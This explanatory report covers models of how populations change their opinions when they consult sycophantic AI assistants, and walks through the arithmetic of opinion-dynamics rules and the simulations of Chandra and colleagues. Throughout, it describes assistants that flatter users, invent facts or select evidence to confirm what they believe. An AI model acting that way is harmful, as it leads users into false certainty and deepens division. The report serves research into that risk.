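# Simulation models of populations that consult belief-validating AI assistants

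## What do these models represent, and what do they try to predict?

AI assistants built on large language models tend to agree with the people who consult them. Researchers have begun to simulate whole populations that use such assistants, to predict how the opinions of millions of users would change if each conversation nudged a user slightly towards what that user already thinks. The nudges might split a population into camps or lead everyone to the same strong view, or their effect might fade as people talk to one another.

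These models belong to opinion dynamics, the study of rules by which people change their opinions under influence, and of what happens to a population that follows them. Mathematicians and social scientists have written down such rules since the 1950s. Many of the models are agent-based, which means they simulate many individual decision-makers following explicit rules to see what pattern they produce together. The "agents" are simulated people, not AI systems. The new element is a validating assistant, an AI assistant whose replies tend to favour what the user already believes, which research papers call sycophancy. Some models simulate only one user. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) shows that even a perfectly rational simulated user can grow confident in an outlandish belief. Population models simulate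 many users, and most of the difficulty comes from how those users influence one another.

### The parts of a model

Every model needs a scale for opinions. The simplest has two values, yes and no. Surveys often use five or eleven points, and theorists usually prefer a continuous range, such as −1 (full opposition) to 1 (full support), with 0 as the neutral point. If the issue is factual, the number can be the probability a person assigns to a claim. The choice of scale matters because people on a yes-or-no scale can switch sides but cannot become more extreme.

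A model also needs a rule for how people change their opinions. *Opinion dynamics* (Starnini, Baumann and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, describes three basic rules. For example, a person at 0.6 might hear a message at 0.2, on a scale where 0 is neutral and positive numbers are in favour. Under assimilation, the person moves towards the message and becomes more moderate. Under distancing, the person moves away from it and becomes more favourable. Under directional updating, only the message's side of the neutral point matters, so the person also becomes more favourable, because 0.2 is in favour. An observer who saw only the change in opinion could not tell distancing from directional updating in this case.

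The third part is a network of contacts, which determines who hears whom. In the easiest version to analyse, everyone hears everyone else. More realistic networks have tightly connected communities, or a few people with very many contacts.

The last part is the response rule, a function that takes the user's opinion and returns the opinion the assistant expresses. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (2026) uses a similar function for AI tools that rewrite or annotate social media posts, so that readers perceive a different opinion from the one the writer holds. With a private assistant, the output goes back to the user whose opinion was the input.

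In an illustrative round of a simulation, four people stand in a line, each in contact only with those next to them, and hold the opinions 0.6, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.6. Each first consults the assistant, whose response rule is to give an opinion 0.2 further from zero than the user's, so the replies are 0.8, 0.4, −0.4 and −0.8. Each person moves a tenth of the way towards the reply, which gives 0.62, 0.22, −0.22 and −0.62. Then they talk to their contacts. The social pull, which is how strongly a person's opinion moves towards the average of their contacts' opinions, is also a tenth, so the round ends at 0.58, 0.218, −0.218 and −0.58.

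The two outer people end the round closer to neutral than they started, because their only contact is more moderate than they are. The two inner people end slightly further from neutral. A computer repeats the round many times, often from many random starting points, and the researcher looks at where the opinions settle.

### Four outcomes that are easy to confuse

Polarization is a population's division into separated camps. Starnini and colleagues give a common measure, the standard deviation of opinions, rescaled to run from 0, when everyone agrees, to 1, when half the population sits at each end of the scale. On a scale from −1 to 1 no rescaling is needed, and opinions spread evenly over the whole range score about 0.58. Other researchers use the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. *An Experimental Method to Study Opinion Diffusion in Human-AI Hybrid Societies* (2026)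 does this for statements coded −1, 0 or 1. Scholars agree on what the two ends of such a measure mean but disagree about how to rank many of the cases between them, because opinions can be widely spread without being split into two camps.

Extremity is the average distance of opinions from the neutral point, on either side. Convergence is a shrinking spread of opinions over time. Accuracy is closeness to the right answer, so it applies only to questions that have one. The classical models mostly treat opinions as subjective and have no variable for the truth, so they can show that people come to agree but not whether what they agree on is correct.

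The table shows an example with four people on the scale from −1 to 1. The last two columns show their average distance from the right answer, first if that answer is 0.7 and then if it is −0.7.

| State | Opinions | Extremity | Polarization | Error if answer is 0.7 | Error if answer is −0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 1.15 |
| Shared strong view | 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.15 | 1.55 |
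| Two camps | −0.9, −0.8, 0.8, 0.9 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Moderate agreement | 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.15 |

Between the start and the shared strong view, every person has moved in the direction they already leaned, as validation should make them do. Extremity has nearly doubled, and polarization has fallen by almost two thirds. Polarization fell because all four began on the same side and the scale has an end, so those who started near neutral had more room to move. If two of them had leaned the other way, the same sort of push would have increased polarization. Whether the shared strong view is an improvement depends on where the truth lies on the scale.

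The same divergence can occur in real data. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), an experimental study, measures polarization by whether AI use makes decisions more extreme in the direction of each person's initial leaning. According to a footnote, this measure can rise while the population's overall division falls if most people lean the same way at the outset. Confusingly, psychologists use the term "group polarization" for a group that moves together towards a more extreme view. In this report's terms, that is rising extremity, and it may well come with convergence.

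### The classical rules

Most models of AI users start from one of three older families. The first is averaging, usually named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. In each round a person's new opinion is a weighted average of everyone's current opinions:

xᵢ(t+1) = aᵢ₁x₁(t) + aᵢ₂x₂(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)

Here xᵢ(t) is the opinion of person i in round t, and aᵢⱼ is the weight that person i gives to person j's opinion. The weights are never negative, and each person's weights add up to 1. For example, if two people start at 0.8 and −0.4, and each gives weight 0.75 to their own opinion and 0.25 to the other's, their opinions after one round are 0.5 and −0.1. The gap halves every round, and both opinions converge to 0.2.

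Consensus is hard to avoid in models where people average one another's opinions. *Opinion Dynamics and Bounded Confidence Models, Analysis, and Simulation* (Hegselmann and Krause, 2002) states that a population always reaches consensus if any two of its members both give some weight to the same third person. This made averaging a poor account of societies that stay divided. Robert Abelson had already wondered in 1964 "what on earth one must assume" for such models to produce a split community.

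One answer is an anchor, a fixed or slowly moving view that keeps drawing a person back. In the model of Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen the anchor is the person's first opinion:

xᵢ(t+1) = gᵢxᵢ(0) + (1 − gᵢ)[aᵢ₁x₁(t) + … + aᵢₙxₙ(t)]

The new quantity gᵢ, between 0 and 1, is the strength of person i's anchor. If both people in the illustration above have an anchor of strength 0.2, they settle at 0.4 and 0, a third of their original distance apart, instead of meeting at 0.2. Hegselmann and Krause repeat a four-person example from Friedkin and Johnsen in which opinions of 25, 25, 75 and 85 end at 60, 60, 75 and 75. The person who starts at 75 listens to nobody. Full agreement is possible in this model only if everyone with an anchor agreed from the start.

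Bounded confidence is the other answer, in which people listen only to views close enough to their own. In Hegselmann and Krause's version, each person moves to the average of all opinions, including their own, that lie within a fixed distance called the confidence bound. Suppose five people hold opinions of −0.8, −0.6, −0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, and the bound is 0.4. After one round, three of them are at −0.6 and two are at 0.7. Opinions then stop changing, because the two groups are 1.3 apart and neither is within the other's bound.

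Deffuant, Neau and colleagues, in *Mixing beliefs among interacting agents*, had published a close relative in 2000. Two randomly chosen people meet, and if their opinions x and x′ differ by less than a threshold, each moves part of the way towards the other:

x → x + μ(x′ − x) and x′ → x′ + μ(x − x′)

The step size μ, which lies between 0 and 0.5, mainly affects how long the process takes, while the threshold determines how many camps remain. Each camp draws in opinions from up to one threshold away on either side, so a scale of length 1 has room for roughly 1/(2 × threshold) camps. A threshold of 0.5 leaves one camp, and 0.2 leaves about two. Deffuant and colleagues point out that the camps form without any difference in private interests or experience of the outside world.

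Under these rules, each new opinion is an average of opinions that somebody already holds or once held, so nobody can finish outside the population's starting range. If the strongest supporter starts at 0.6, nobody can reach 0.7. Opinions can move past that range only under some other influence, and a validating assistant is one candidate.

### A private source that adapts to its listener

Some of these models have long included outside influence. Starnini and colleagues describe a 1968 version by Michael Taylor in which people are drawn towards each other and also towards fixed communication sources, much as an audience is drawn towards a newspaper or a broadcaster. Each source holds one position for all its listeners, whereas in most models a neighbour's own view shifts in response to the people who hear it.

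A validating assistant takes a different position with each user, which pushes opinions apart, whereas a broadcaster that sends everyone the same message draws them together. Suppose three users hold opinions at −0.6, 0.1 and 0.6, and each moves a tenth of the way towards what they hear. A broadcaster at 0.2 moves them to −0.52, 0.11 and 0.56, so the gap between the outermost two shrinks from 1.2 to 1.08, as it would wherever the broadcaster stood. An assistant that answers each user 0.2 further out on their own side moves them to −0.62, 0.12 and 0.62, and the gap grows to 1.24. The replies are private, so nobody else hears them or can object.

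Actual assistants may do some of both. In *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026) fitted the classical rules to discussions among language models. Adding a constant pull towards one opinion, like a broadcaster's, cut the error in predicting the average opinion by up to 88%. The pull was specific to the language model and the topic.

If the assistant merely repeats the user's opinion, the opinion doesn't change under assimilation, since its distance to the message is zero. Starnini and colleagues note that directional updating is the only one of the three basic rules under which people who hear their own view back become more convinced of it. So two modellers can agree on how an assistant behaves and still reach different conclusions, because they disagree about how people respond to hearing their own view.

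An exact echo could still matter under averaging if it led people to give less weight to others' views. Hegselmann and Krause describe a case with two people, one who never changes their opinion and one who listens less and less. If the listener's weight on the other person falls as 1/t, where t is the number of the round, the listener still eventually comes to agree with the other person. If it falls as 1/t², the listener moves only halfway. People's growing reliance on their own echoed views would therefore have to displace other people's views quite fast to preserve a disagreement that talking would otherwise resolve.

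Assistants can also adapt to users over time. Many now keep a profile of the user, and Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, found that placing a matching profile before the question raised unwarranted agreement by about 7 percentage points across 14 language models. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), an assistant that learns only from past preferences adapts only to its users as they used to be. Users can also influence an assistant within a single conversation, so the experiment in *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025) gave 266 people either fixed statements, an ordinary chatbot or a personalized one, and tracked both parties' positions.

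### What validation is and where it comes from

Researchers define sycophancy differently. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, study agreement with a false belief that the user has stated or implied. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also count only agreement that the context does not warrant, since there is nothing wrong with confirming a correct belief. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, look at approval of the person. In their example, a user confesses to having done something wrong and the assistant replies that they did what was right for them, which flatters the user while contradicting their stated belief. A response rule on a single opinion scale captures agreement with a claim reasonably well, but it hardly captures this kind of reassurance. Warranted and unwarranted agreement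 are also indistinguishable in a model with no right answer.

The usual explanation for validation is training on human approval. Raters compare pairs of replies, a second model learns from their choices to score replies, and the developer then adjusts the assistant towards replies that score well. If raters somewhat prefer replies that agree with the user, the scores reflect that preference and the adjustment amplifies it. Shapira and colleagues derive the size of this effect. In the simplest case, where all agreeing replies earn one score and all correcting replies another, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^(βd). Here β is how strongly training favours high scores, and d is how much higher agreeing replies score than correcting ones.

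Suppose that an assistant endorses a certain mistake 40% of the time before this training, and that raters pick the endorsing reply in 62% of comparisons, which corresponds to a score advantage of 0.5. With a training pressure of 1, the assistant endorses the mistake 52% of the time, and with a pressure of 2, it does so 64% of the time. If raters favour correction, training makes the assistant endorse the mistake less often. Shapira and colleagues tested publicly available scoring models on questions to which a user had attached a wrong answer or a challenge. On roughly 30–40% of these questions, replies that agreed with the user scored higher on average.

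Newer evidence suggests that human approval contributes to sycophancy but is not its main source. Bhattacharjee and colleagues examined three large collections of human ratings. Raters preferred the more agreeable reply more often than the less agreeable one, but only by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the preference was often strongest where agreement was appropriate anyway. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three openly documented families of language models after each stage of training. The models were about as sycophantic before preference training as after it, and that training raised the sycophancy score in only four of nine comparisons. Yang and colleagues attribute more of the sycophancy to the example conversations and general text that developers choose for the earlier stages.

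A modeller can take the assistant's bias as given, whatever its origin, but cannot so easily leave out how users react to it. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, people rated validating replies as better, trusted the assistant more and were more willing to use it again. If that holds outside the laboratory, the number of conversations each person has depends on how much the assistant agrees with them, and a model that fixes this number in advance would miss the effect.

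## How can a small bias in each conversation add up?

One conversation with a validating assistant may shift a user's opinion only slightly. Whether these shifts add up depends on what else moves the opinion in the meantime. The model below illustrates this with three forces, using terms common in the literature. Its numbers make the arithmetic easy and do not come from measurements.

### Three forces on one opinion

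Opinions x again run from −1 to 1. In each round, every person's opinion changes by

w(average − x) + c[g x(1 − x²) + k(v − x)]

The first term is the social pull, of strength w, towards the average opinion of the whole population. Using that average in place of each person's actual contacts is a mean-field approximation that makes the model solvable on paper. The square bracket contains the assistant's influence, and c, the weight of consulting, sets how much of it reaches the user in each round. Validation, of strength g, pushes users further from neutral in the direction they already lean. The factor x(1 − x²) is zero at neutral, where there is no leaning to validate, and at the ends of the scale, where opinions cannot become more extreme. It peaks at about 0.58. The last term is the pull of information, of strength k, which draws every user towards the same position v.

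Suppose the social pull is 0.01, the weight of consulting is 0.1, validation is 0.2 and the pull of information is zero. A user who starts at 0.5, in a population that averages zero, loses 0.005 to the social pull and gains 0.0075 from validation, ending the round at 0.5025.

### When differences between people grow

Take two people who both hold opinions close to neutral. For them x² is tiny, so validation pushes each by roughly cg times their own opinion. The population average and the information v are the same for both, and they cancel out when one person's equation is subtracted from the other's. Each round therefore multiplies the difference between the two by

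1 − w + c(g − k)

The difference compounds like interest. With c = 0.1, g = 0.2 and k = 0, the assistant adds 2% to it each round. A social pull of 0.015 leaves a net gain of 0.5% a round, so the difference doubles in about 139 rounds. With the same assistant but a social pull of 0.035, the difference shrinks by 1.5% a round and halves in about 46 rounds.

The social pull alone could not produce such growth. In *Biased Assimilation, Homophily and the Dynamics of Polarization*, Dandekar, Goel and Lee (2012) prove that repeated averaging never increases the sum of squared differences between people in contact, even if people mix almost entirely with like-minded people.

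*Escape from Delusional Echo Trap* (Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Chakrabarti, 2026) models a similar contest in a single user. It measures belief in log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the probability that a claim is true to the probability that it is false. The strength of the feedback, a, is the assistant's tendency to echo multiplied by the user's taste for flattery, and r is the rate at which the user would otherwise waver between the two views. Near even odds, the user's belief grows at the rate a − 2r. When a is less than 2r, this rate is negative, so flattery does not push the user into an extreme belief.

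### Two lasting camps or one shared extreme

Growth near neutral does not reveal where opinions end up. With no information term, suppose half the population sits at s and the other half at −s. The average is zero, so the social pull draws the first half back by ws, while validation pushes it out by cgs(1 − s²). The two balance at

s = √(1 − w/(cg))

For a social pull of 0.01 and cg = 0.02, the camps sit at plus and minus 0.71.

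The two camps stay there only if they recover from small disturbances. Suppose some event shifts everyone slightly in the positive direction. The average shifts equally, so the social pull does not counter the change, and only validation can restore the balance. If the camps lie further out than 0.58, where validation peaks, the shift strengthens the outward push on the negative camp and weakens it on the positive camp, so both drift back. If they lie closer in, both effects reverse and the shift grows. Since s² must exceed one third, two equal camps last only if the social pull is below two thirds of cg, or 0.0133 in this example.

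| Social pull w | Small differences | Two equal camps | Lasting outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | double in about 70 rounds | at ±0.71, stable | two camps, or everyone at one end |
| 0.015 | double in about 139 rounds | at ±0.50, unstable | everyone at one end |
| 0.035 | halve in about 46 rounds | none | everyone at one end |

In the middle row, early data can mislead because differences between people grow at first, but the division cannot last. Near neutral, the average's distance from neutral grows by 2% a round however strong the social pull is, because people who move together do not hold one another back. A slight initial lean in the average grows about sixteenfold in the time that differences take to double.

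Stronger mixing therefore ends the division but doesn't make opinions moderate. With a social pull of 0.035, a population that has already agreed on an opinion of 0.01 reaches 0.9 after about 270 rounds. Polarization is then zero and extremity is close to its maximum. Weaker validation produces the same result more slowly. If each round represented a week, this would take more than five years, and many other things could change people's opinions in that time. The model also leaves out anchors, which would hold people back from extreme opinions.

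Whether two camps persist also depends on where people start. If everyone starts on the positive side, everyone ends at 1, however weak the social pull. Unequal camps persist over a smaller range of ratios than equal ones. Zanette's *Globally coupled bistable elements as a model of group decision making* found this with the same equation, in a study of voters who follow opinion polls. For both camps to persist, the ratio w/(cg) must be below two thirds if the division is even, but below about 0.592 if it is 52:48. Putting a 60:40 division into Zanette's formula gives a limit of about 0.467. At the ratio of 0.5 in the first row of the table, a 52:48 division could therefore persist, while in a 60:40 division the majority would win everybody over. A lone dissenter could hold out only if the ratio were below one quarter.

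This order of outcomes does not depend on the particular formula. Banisch and Wessels (2024), in *Mean-field analysis for cognitively-grounded opinion dynamics with confirmation bias*, simulate people who exchange arguments for and against something and more readily accept those that fit their existing view. Without that bias, the population settles on a moderate consensus. A weak bias produces an extreme consensus, and only a stronger one produces two camps. In their full simulation, the two camps also eventually collapse into an extreme consensus, but the time this takes grows exponentially with the strength of the bias. *A model for the competition between political mono-polarization and bi-polarization* (2020) finds that chance fluctuations eventually destroy two camps in any finite population. If the drift towards the average is weak, the expected time until this happens grows exponentially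 with the number of people, so the division could be practically permanent in a large society.

### When information outweighs validation

An assistant that flatters its users also gives them information, some of which is the same for everyone. If the pull of information is 0.3, validation is 0.2, and there is no social pull, each round multiplies small differences between people by 0.99, halving them in about 69 rounds. People come to agree even though they never speak to one another and the assistant validates them as much as before.

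The opinion they converge on depends on both the information and the validation. If the information is neutral, everyone ends at neutral, but if it stands at 0.5, everyone ends at about 0.73, because validation keeps pushing opinions past the level the information supports. Measuring only the spread of opinions would show the convergence but not the overshoot.

With no social pull, more frequent use doesn't change this end point, only how quickly beliefs reach it, because the weight of consulting multiplies both parts of the assistant's influence equally. Heavier use makes small differences grow faster if validation is stronger than the pull of information, and disappear faster if it is weaker. A test of how often an assistant agrees with people measures only g, so it cannot show which case applies. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* therefore measures the effect on users' decisions separately.

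The result depends on everyone receiving the same information. Ghosh and colleagues consider an assistant that cites only genuine evidence but selects it to suit the user. In their equations, this evidence adds to the feedback instead of opposing it, and its accuracy gives no protection. In *The impact of social media on polarization in the society* (Pranesh and Gupta, 2024), each person has a media feed that responds to their opinion. A population inclined to split does so when the feeds reinforce people's views, but it can reach a neutral consensus when the feeds contradict them. An assistant that contradicted its users would have a negative g.

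### Amplifying, repeating and displacing

Public discussion often describes validating assistants as echo chambers, but an echo can affect opinions in three ways, and the model treats each differently.

An assistant amplifies a view when it leaves the user with a stronger version of it, which is what g represents. The assistant can do this without exaggerating, because the user may mistake a repetition of their own view for evidence. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) analyzes an assistant that picks examples to fit the user's hypothesis instead of drawing them from the world. A rational user who takes these examples at face value grows more confident even if the hypothesis is wrong, because the cases that would have exposed the error never appear.

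If an assistant returns a view unchanged and the user gives it no extra weight, g is zero in the model and differences shrink at the rate set by the social pull. Real repetition probably has some effect. Hassan and Barber (2021), in *The effects of repetition frequency on the illusory truth effect*, showed people trivia statements up to 27 times and asked a week later how true they seemed. Belief rose with repetition, but the second showing brought the largest gain and each further one added less. The statements were unfamiliar, so the gain may be different for an opinion the user already holds.

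When the assistant displaces other sources, people give less weight to one another, which lowers w. Suppose w falls from 0.035 to 0.015. If the assistant merely repeats, differences still disappear, but they take about 46 rounds to halve instead of about 19. If it also amplifies at the earlier rate of 2% a round, differences halve in about 46 rounds at the higher w but double in 139 rounds at the lower one. Displacement alone can therefore only slow agreement, but it can cause differences to grow when combined with an amount of amplification that would otherwise be harmless.

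There is some evidence of displacement in personal advice. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 people to a validating, neutral or challenging assistant, or to none. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations with it over three weeks. People generally preferred to seek advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points smaller on a seven-point scale with the validating assistant than with the neutral one. The time they spent with others did not measurably change. Since w stands for influence and not for hours of contact, it could fall even if people spent as much time with others, but the experiment did not measure how much friends still changed people's minds.

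### Why one conversation's effect cannot simply be multiplied

Multiplying the effect of one conversation in an experiment by the number of conversations people have can give the wrong total. In the illustrative model, validation moves a user with an opinion of 0.1 by about 0.002 in the first round. Multiplying by 100 rounds predicts an opinion of 0.30, but a user who talks only to the assistant reaches 0.59, because each step makes the next one larger. If the same user lives among people whose opinions average zero, with a social pull of 0.035, the opinion falls to 0.02. After 500 rounds, multiplying predicts 1.09, which is off the scale.

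Effects also fade between conversations. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), a conversation with a persuasive AI shifted attitudes by 12.9 percentage points at first, but by only 1.9 when the researchers asked again 5 to 10 months later. As an illustration, suppose this decline took ten months at a constant rate of about 17% a month. Someone who had one such conversation every month would then accumulate at most about 5.7 times the initial effect of a single conversation, however long they continued.

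People may also respond differently to the twentieth conversation than to the first. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, users felt increasingly understood by the validating assistant over the three weeks, but their certainty in their own views stayed flat or fell slightly. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, compared assistants that sought a personal relationship with users to assistants that avoided one. Users found the relationship-seeking assistants 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale in the first session, but only 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Over the same month, users' sadness at the end of conversations increased. Measuring only the first session would therefore have overstated the long-run effect on engagement and understated the effect on sadness.

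Experimental conversations may also differ from ordinary ones. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Kalla (2026) gave some of 3,160 participants a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. Over eight weeks, this moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by one openly persuasive conversation. Because the chatbot opposed its users, the result is weak evidence about validation, but it shows that a figure from a dedicated conversation can greatly overestimate the effect of everyday use.

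Multiplying the bias in each conversation by the number of conversations can also underestimate the total effect, because users pass their changed opinions on to others. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* simulates AI tools that alter the posts people read. In its simulations, the long-run shift in average opinion was up to 8.9 times the average bias that the AI introduced in a single pass.

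## What happens when each person talks only to a validating assistant?

A population whose members never talk to one another is many copies of a single user, so running a model of one conversation thousands of times shows what would happen to all of them. Chandra and colleagues' model of a perfectly rational user can be used this way.

### One round of conversation

The user wants to know whether a claim is true, for example that vaccines are safe. The claim is true in the simulations, but neither she nor the assistant has this information, and she starts by giving the claim a 50% chance of being true. Each round has four steps.

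1. The user states a view. She picks it at random in proportion to her belief, so if she thinks the claim is 70% likely to be false, she calls it false in 70% of such rounds.
2. The assistant privately draws two facts, which might be the day's headlines. Each fact supports the claim with probability 3/5 if the claim is true and 2/5 if it is false.
3. The assistant picks a reply. With a probability called the validation rate, π, it gives the reply that most strengthens the view she has just stated. Otherwise it picks one of the two facts at random and reports it truthfully.
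4. The user updates her belief by Bayes' rule, the formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence.

The assistant is not designed to promote a particular answer. An inventing assistant can make up a fact to validate the user, while a factual one can only choose between the two real facts. A naive user assumes every reply is impartial. An informed user knows how the assistant works but not how often it validates, so she estimates the validation rate and the truth of the claim together.

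Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds each at every validation rate from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They counted the conversations in which the user ever reached 99% confidence that the claim was false ("false certainty" below). They take 50–70% as a rough guide to the validation rate of real assistants, based on another group's benchmark.

### What the simulations found

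False certainty is very rare with an impartial assistant. When a naive user talks to an inventing assistant, false certainty becomes more common as the validation rate rises, and at full validation it occurs in half of all conversations. The table compares the four combinations of user and assistant against the impartial assistant.

| | Naive user | Informed user |
|---|---|---|
| Inventing assistant | Detectably more false certainty from a rate of 0.1, reaching 50% at a rate of 1 | Detectably more at rates from 0.1 to 0.5, with a decline from about 0.6 |
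| Factual assistant | Less than with the inventing assistant, but still detectably more from a rate of 0.1 | Detectably more from a rate of 0.2, and more than with the inventing assistant |

According to PPC Land's *Always sycophantic chatbots deluded 50% of simulated users, MIT model finds*, the scales in the two columns of charts stop at 1.5% for informed users and 60% for naive users.

The informed user is most at risk when the assistant validates at a middling rate, because she then has good reason to take its replies seriously. If it validates constantly, she notices and learns to ignore it. This protects her from the falsehood but leaves her belief near 50%, since she has no other way to find out the truth.

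A factual validating assistant is harder to detect than one that can invent facts. For example, an impartial assistant agrees with an undecided user in 50% of rounds. One that always validates agrees in 100% of rounds if it can invent facts, but in only 74% if it cannot, because sometimes neither fact would validate the user. Chandra and colleagues suggest that the factual assistant misleads informed users more often because it is harder to detect.

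They also ran a control to separate the effect of validation from that of plain falsehood. In the control, the assistant replaces validating replies with random ones that don't depend on what the user has said. Random replies also cause some false certainty, but for naive users the validating assistant causes more at every rate above zero.

### Why a false belief can sustain itself

The naive user gives every reply the same weight. A reply against the claim is 1.5 times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true, so it multiplies her odds that the claim is false by 1.5. A reply for the claim divides them by 1.5. False certainty requires odds of 99 to 1, so she needs twelve more replies against the claim than for it. Eleven more give odds of about 86 to 1, and twelve give about 130 to 1.

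Whether she stays there depends on the replies she gets once she is nearly certain. By then she calls the claim false in almost every round. The inventing assistant backs her whenever it validates, and by chance in two fifths of its impartial replies. The probability that the next reply supports the falsehood is therefore

π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.6π

This exceeds one half when the validation rate π is above 1/6, and the replies then push her further into the false belief on average.

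The factual assistant can validate her only if at least one of its two facts goes against the claim. Both support it with probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, so validation succeeds in 64% of attempts. The probability becomes

0.64π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.24π

which exceeds one half when the validation rate is above 5/12, or about 0.42.

Below these thresholds, the replies eventually lead her back to the truth. But the simulations count everyone who reaches false certainty even briefly, and any validation makes a surplus of twelve more likely. The return can also take longer than the whole simulated conversation. With an inventing assistant and a validation rate of 0.1, for example, a user at false certainty would need roughly 120 rounds at the average pace to return to even odds.

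The next table is also an illustration. It uses the same rules to calculate, for naive users whose conversations never end, the share who ever reach false certainty and the share who stay there permanently.

| Validation rate | Inventing: ever | Inventing: for good | Factual: ever | Factual: for good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 3.3% | 0% | 1.3% | 0% |
| 0.5 | 31% | 31% | 6% | 3% |
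| 1 | 50% | 50% | 15% | 15% |

The factual assistant offers less protection when it has more facts to choose from. Chandra and colleagues set the number at two for convenience. With n facts, validation fails only if all of them support the claim, which has probability 0.6ⁿ. The threshold then becomes 0.1/(0.6 − 0.6ⁿ). This is 0.19 with five facts and 0.17 with ten, the latter almost the same as for the inventing assistant. A ban on inventing facts would therefore do little to protect a naive user on a topic with plenty of material on both sides.

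For an undecided user, the inventing assistant and the random control support the falsehood equally often, with probability 0.4 + 0.1π. The random assistant's probability stays the same whatever the user comes to believe and never exceeds one half, while the inventing assistant's rises as her belief in the falsehood grows. By an illustrative calculation, random replies at a rate of 1 would lead about 23% of users to false certainty within 100 rounds, compared with 50% for validating replies.

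### From one user to a divided population

The 10,000 runs can be read as a population of identical people who start with the same belief and never meet. With an impartial assistant, they all eventually reach the truth, but with a validating one, naive users split into two confident groups. In the illustration with an inventing assistant and a validation rate of 0.5, 31% end up certain of the falsehood and 69% certain of the truth. When beliefs are scored from −1 (certain the claim is false) to 1 (certain it is true), polarization rises from 0 to about 0.92.

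In the previous section's model, two people with the same opinion would never diverge, because validation could only widen an existing difference. In this model, chance creates a difference when one user voices a doubt in the first round and another does not, and the replies they receive then favour different sides.

Chandra and colleagues write that at full validation the outcome depends on the opinion a user first expresses. That opinion makes one outcome more likely but does not guarantee it. After one validating reply the user is only 60% confident in her view, so she still states the opposite view in 40% of such rounds. In an illustrative calculation, she ends up on the side she named first about 74% of the time.

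A small initial lean also affects the outcome. If the users in the 0.5 example began 60% confident in the falsehood, 47% of them would end up certain of it, compared with 18% if they began 60% confident in the truth. By contrast, most informed users with a heavily validating assistant would remain undecided. As a population, they would show little polarization or extremity, but they would also be less accurate than if they had used an impartial assistant.

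### What "ideal Bayesian" means here

Chandra and colleagues treat their ideal user as an upper limit on how well real people could resist a validating assistant. The naive user, however, is ideal only in how she updates her beliefs. She starts from the false assumption that the assistant's choice of reply does not depend on what she has said, and Bayes' rule does not correct an assumption she never questions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* also relies on a user who makes this kind of mistake.

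A user with correct assumptions is mathematically protected against false certainty. If the claim is true and the assistant is impartial, each reply multiplies her odds on the falsehood by 1.5 with probability 0.4 and by 2/3 with probability 0.6. These odds start at 1, and since 0.4 × 1.5 + 0.6 × 2/3 = 1, their average across many users stays at 1. If more than one user in 99 reached odds of 99 to 1 and stopped there, the average would exceed 1. False certainty can therefore affect at most about 1% of such users, however long they talk.

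The same limit holds for the informed user on average across all the validation rates she considers possible, although the figure can be somewhat higher at a particular rate. This fits the low rates in the simulations. Most of the 50% result therefore comes from the naive user's misunderstanding of the assistant. Informed users still show a small increase, which Chandra and colleagues consider dangerous because so many people use chatbots. They compare the effect to that of a prosecutor who can raise the conviction rate by choosing what to investigate, even if the judge knows what the prosecutor is doing.

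Economists had already studied people who learn with a wrong model of their surroundings. *Berk-Nash Equilibrium* (2014) explains that a Bayesian expects her beliefs to settle down, but they may not if her model rules out the true process. *Asymptotic Behavior of Bayesian Learners with Misspecified Models* (2019) describes how the learner's behaviour also affects the feedback she gets, which she then interprets through the same wrong model. In a conversation with a validating assistant, she affects the feedback by saying what she thinks.

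The naive user may see little reason to doubt her model. If the claim really were false, she would expect an impartial assistant to back her in 60% of rounds. When she is falsely certain, an inventing assistant with a validation rate of 1/3 backs her in exactly 60% of rounds, and a factual assistant never backs her in more than 64%, even at full validation. She could learn more by stating the opposite view and checking whether the evidence changes. Ghosh and colleagues propose a similar test, in which an undecided user opens several separate conversations, expresses a slight lean in each, and checks whether the assistant supplies conflicting evidence.

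People can be more resistant than the naive user, who treats each reply as new, independent evidence and gives it full weight. Someone who gave chatbot replies half that weight would need a surplus of 23 to reach false certainty instead of 12, and many conversations would end before that. A real chatbot may also repeat a fact, which a sensible person would not count twice.

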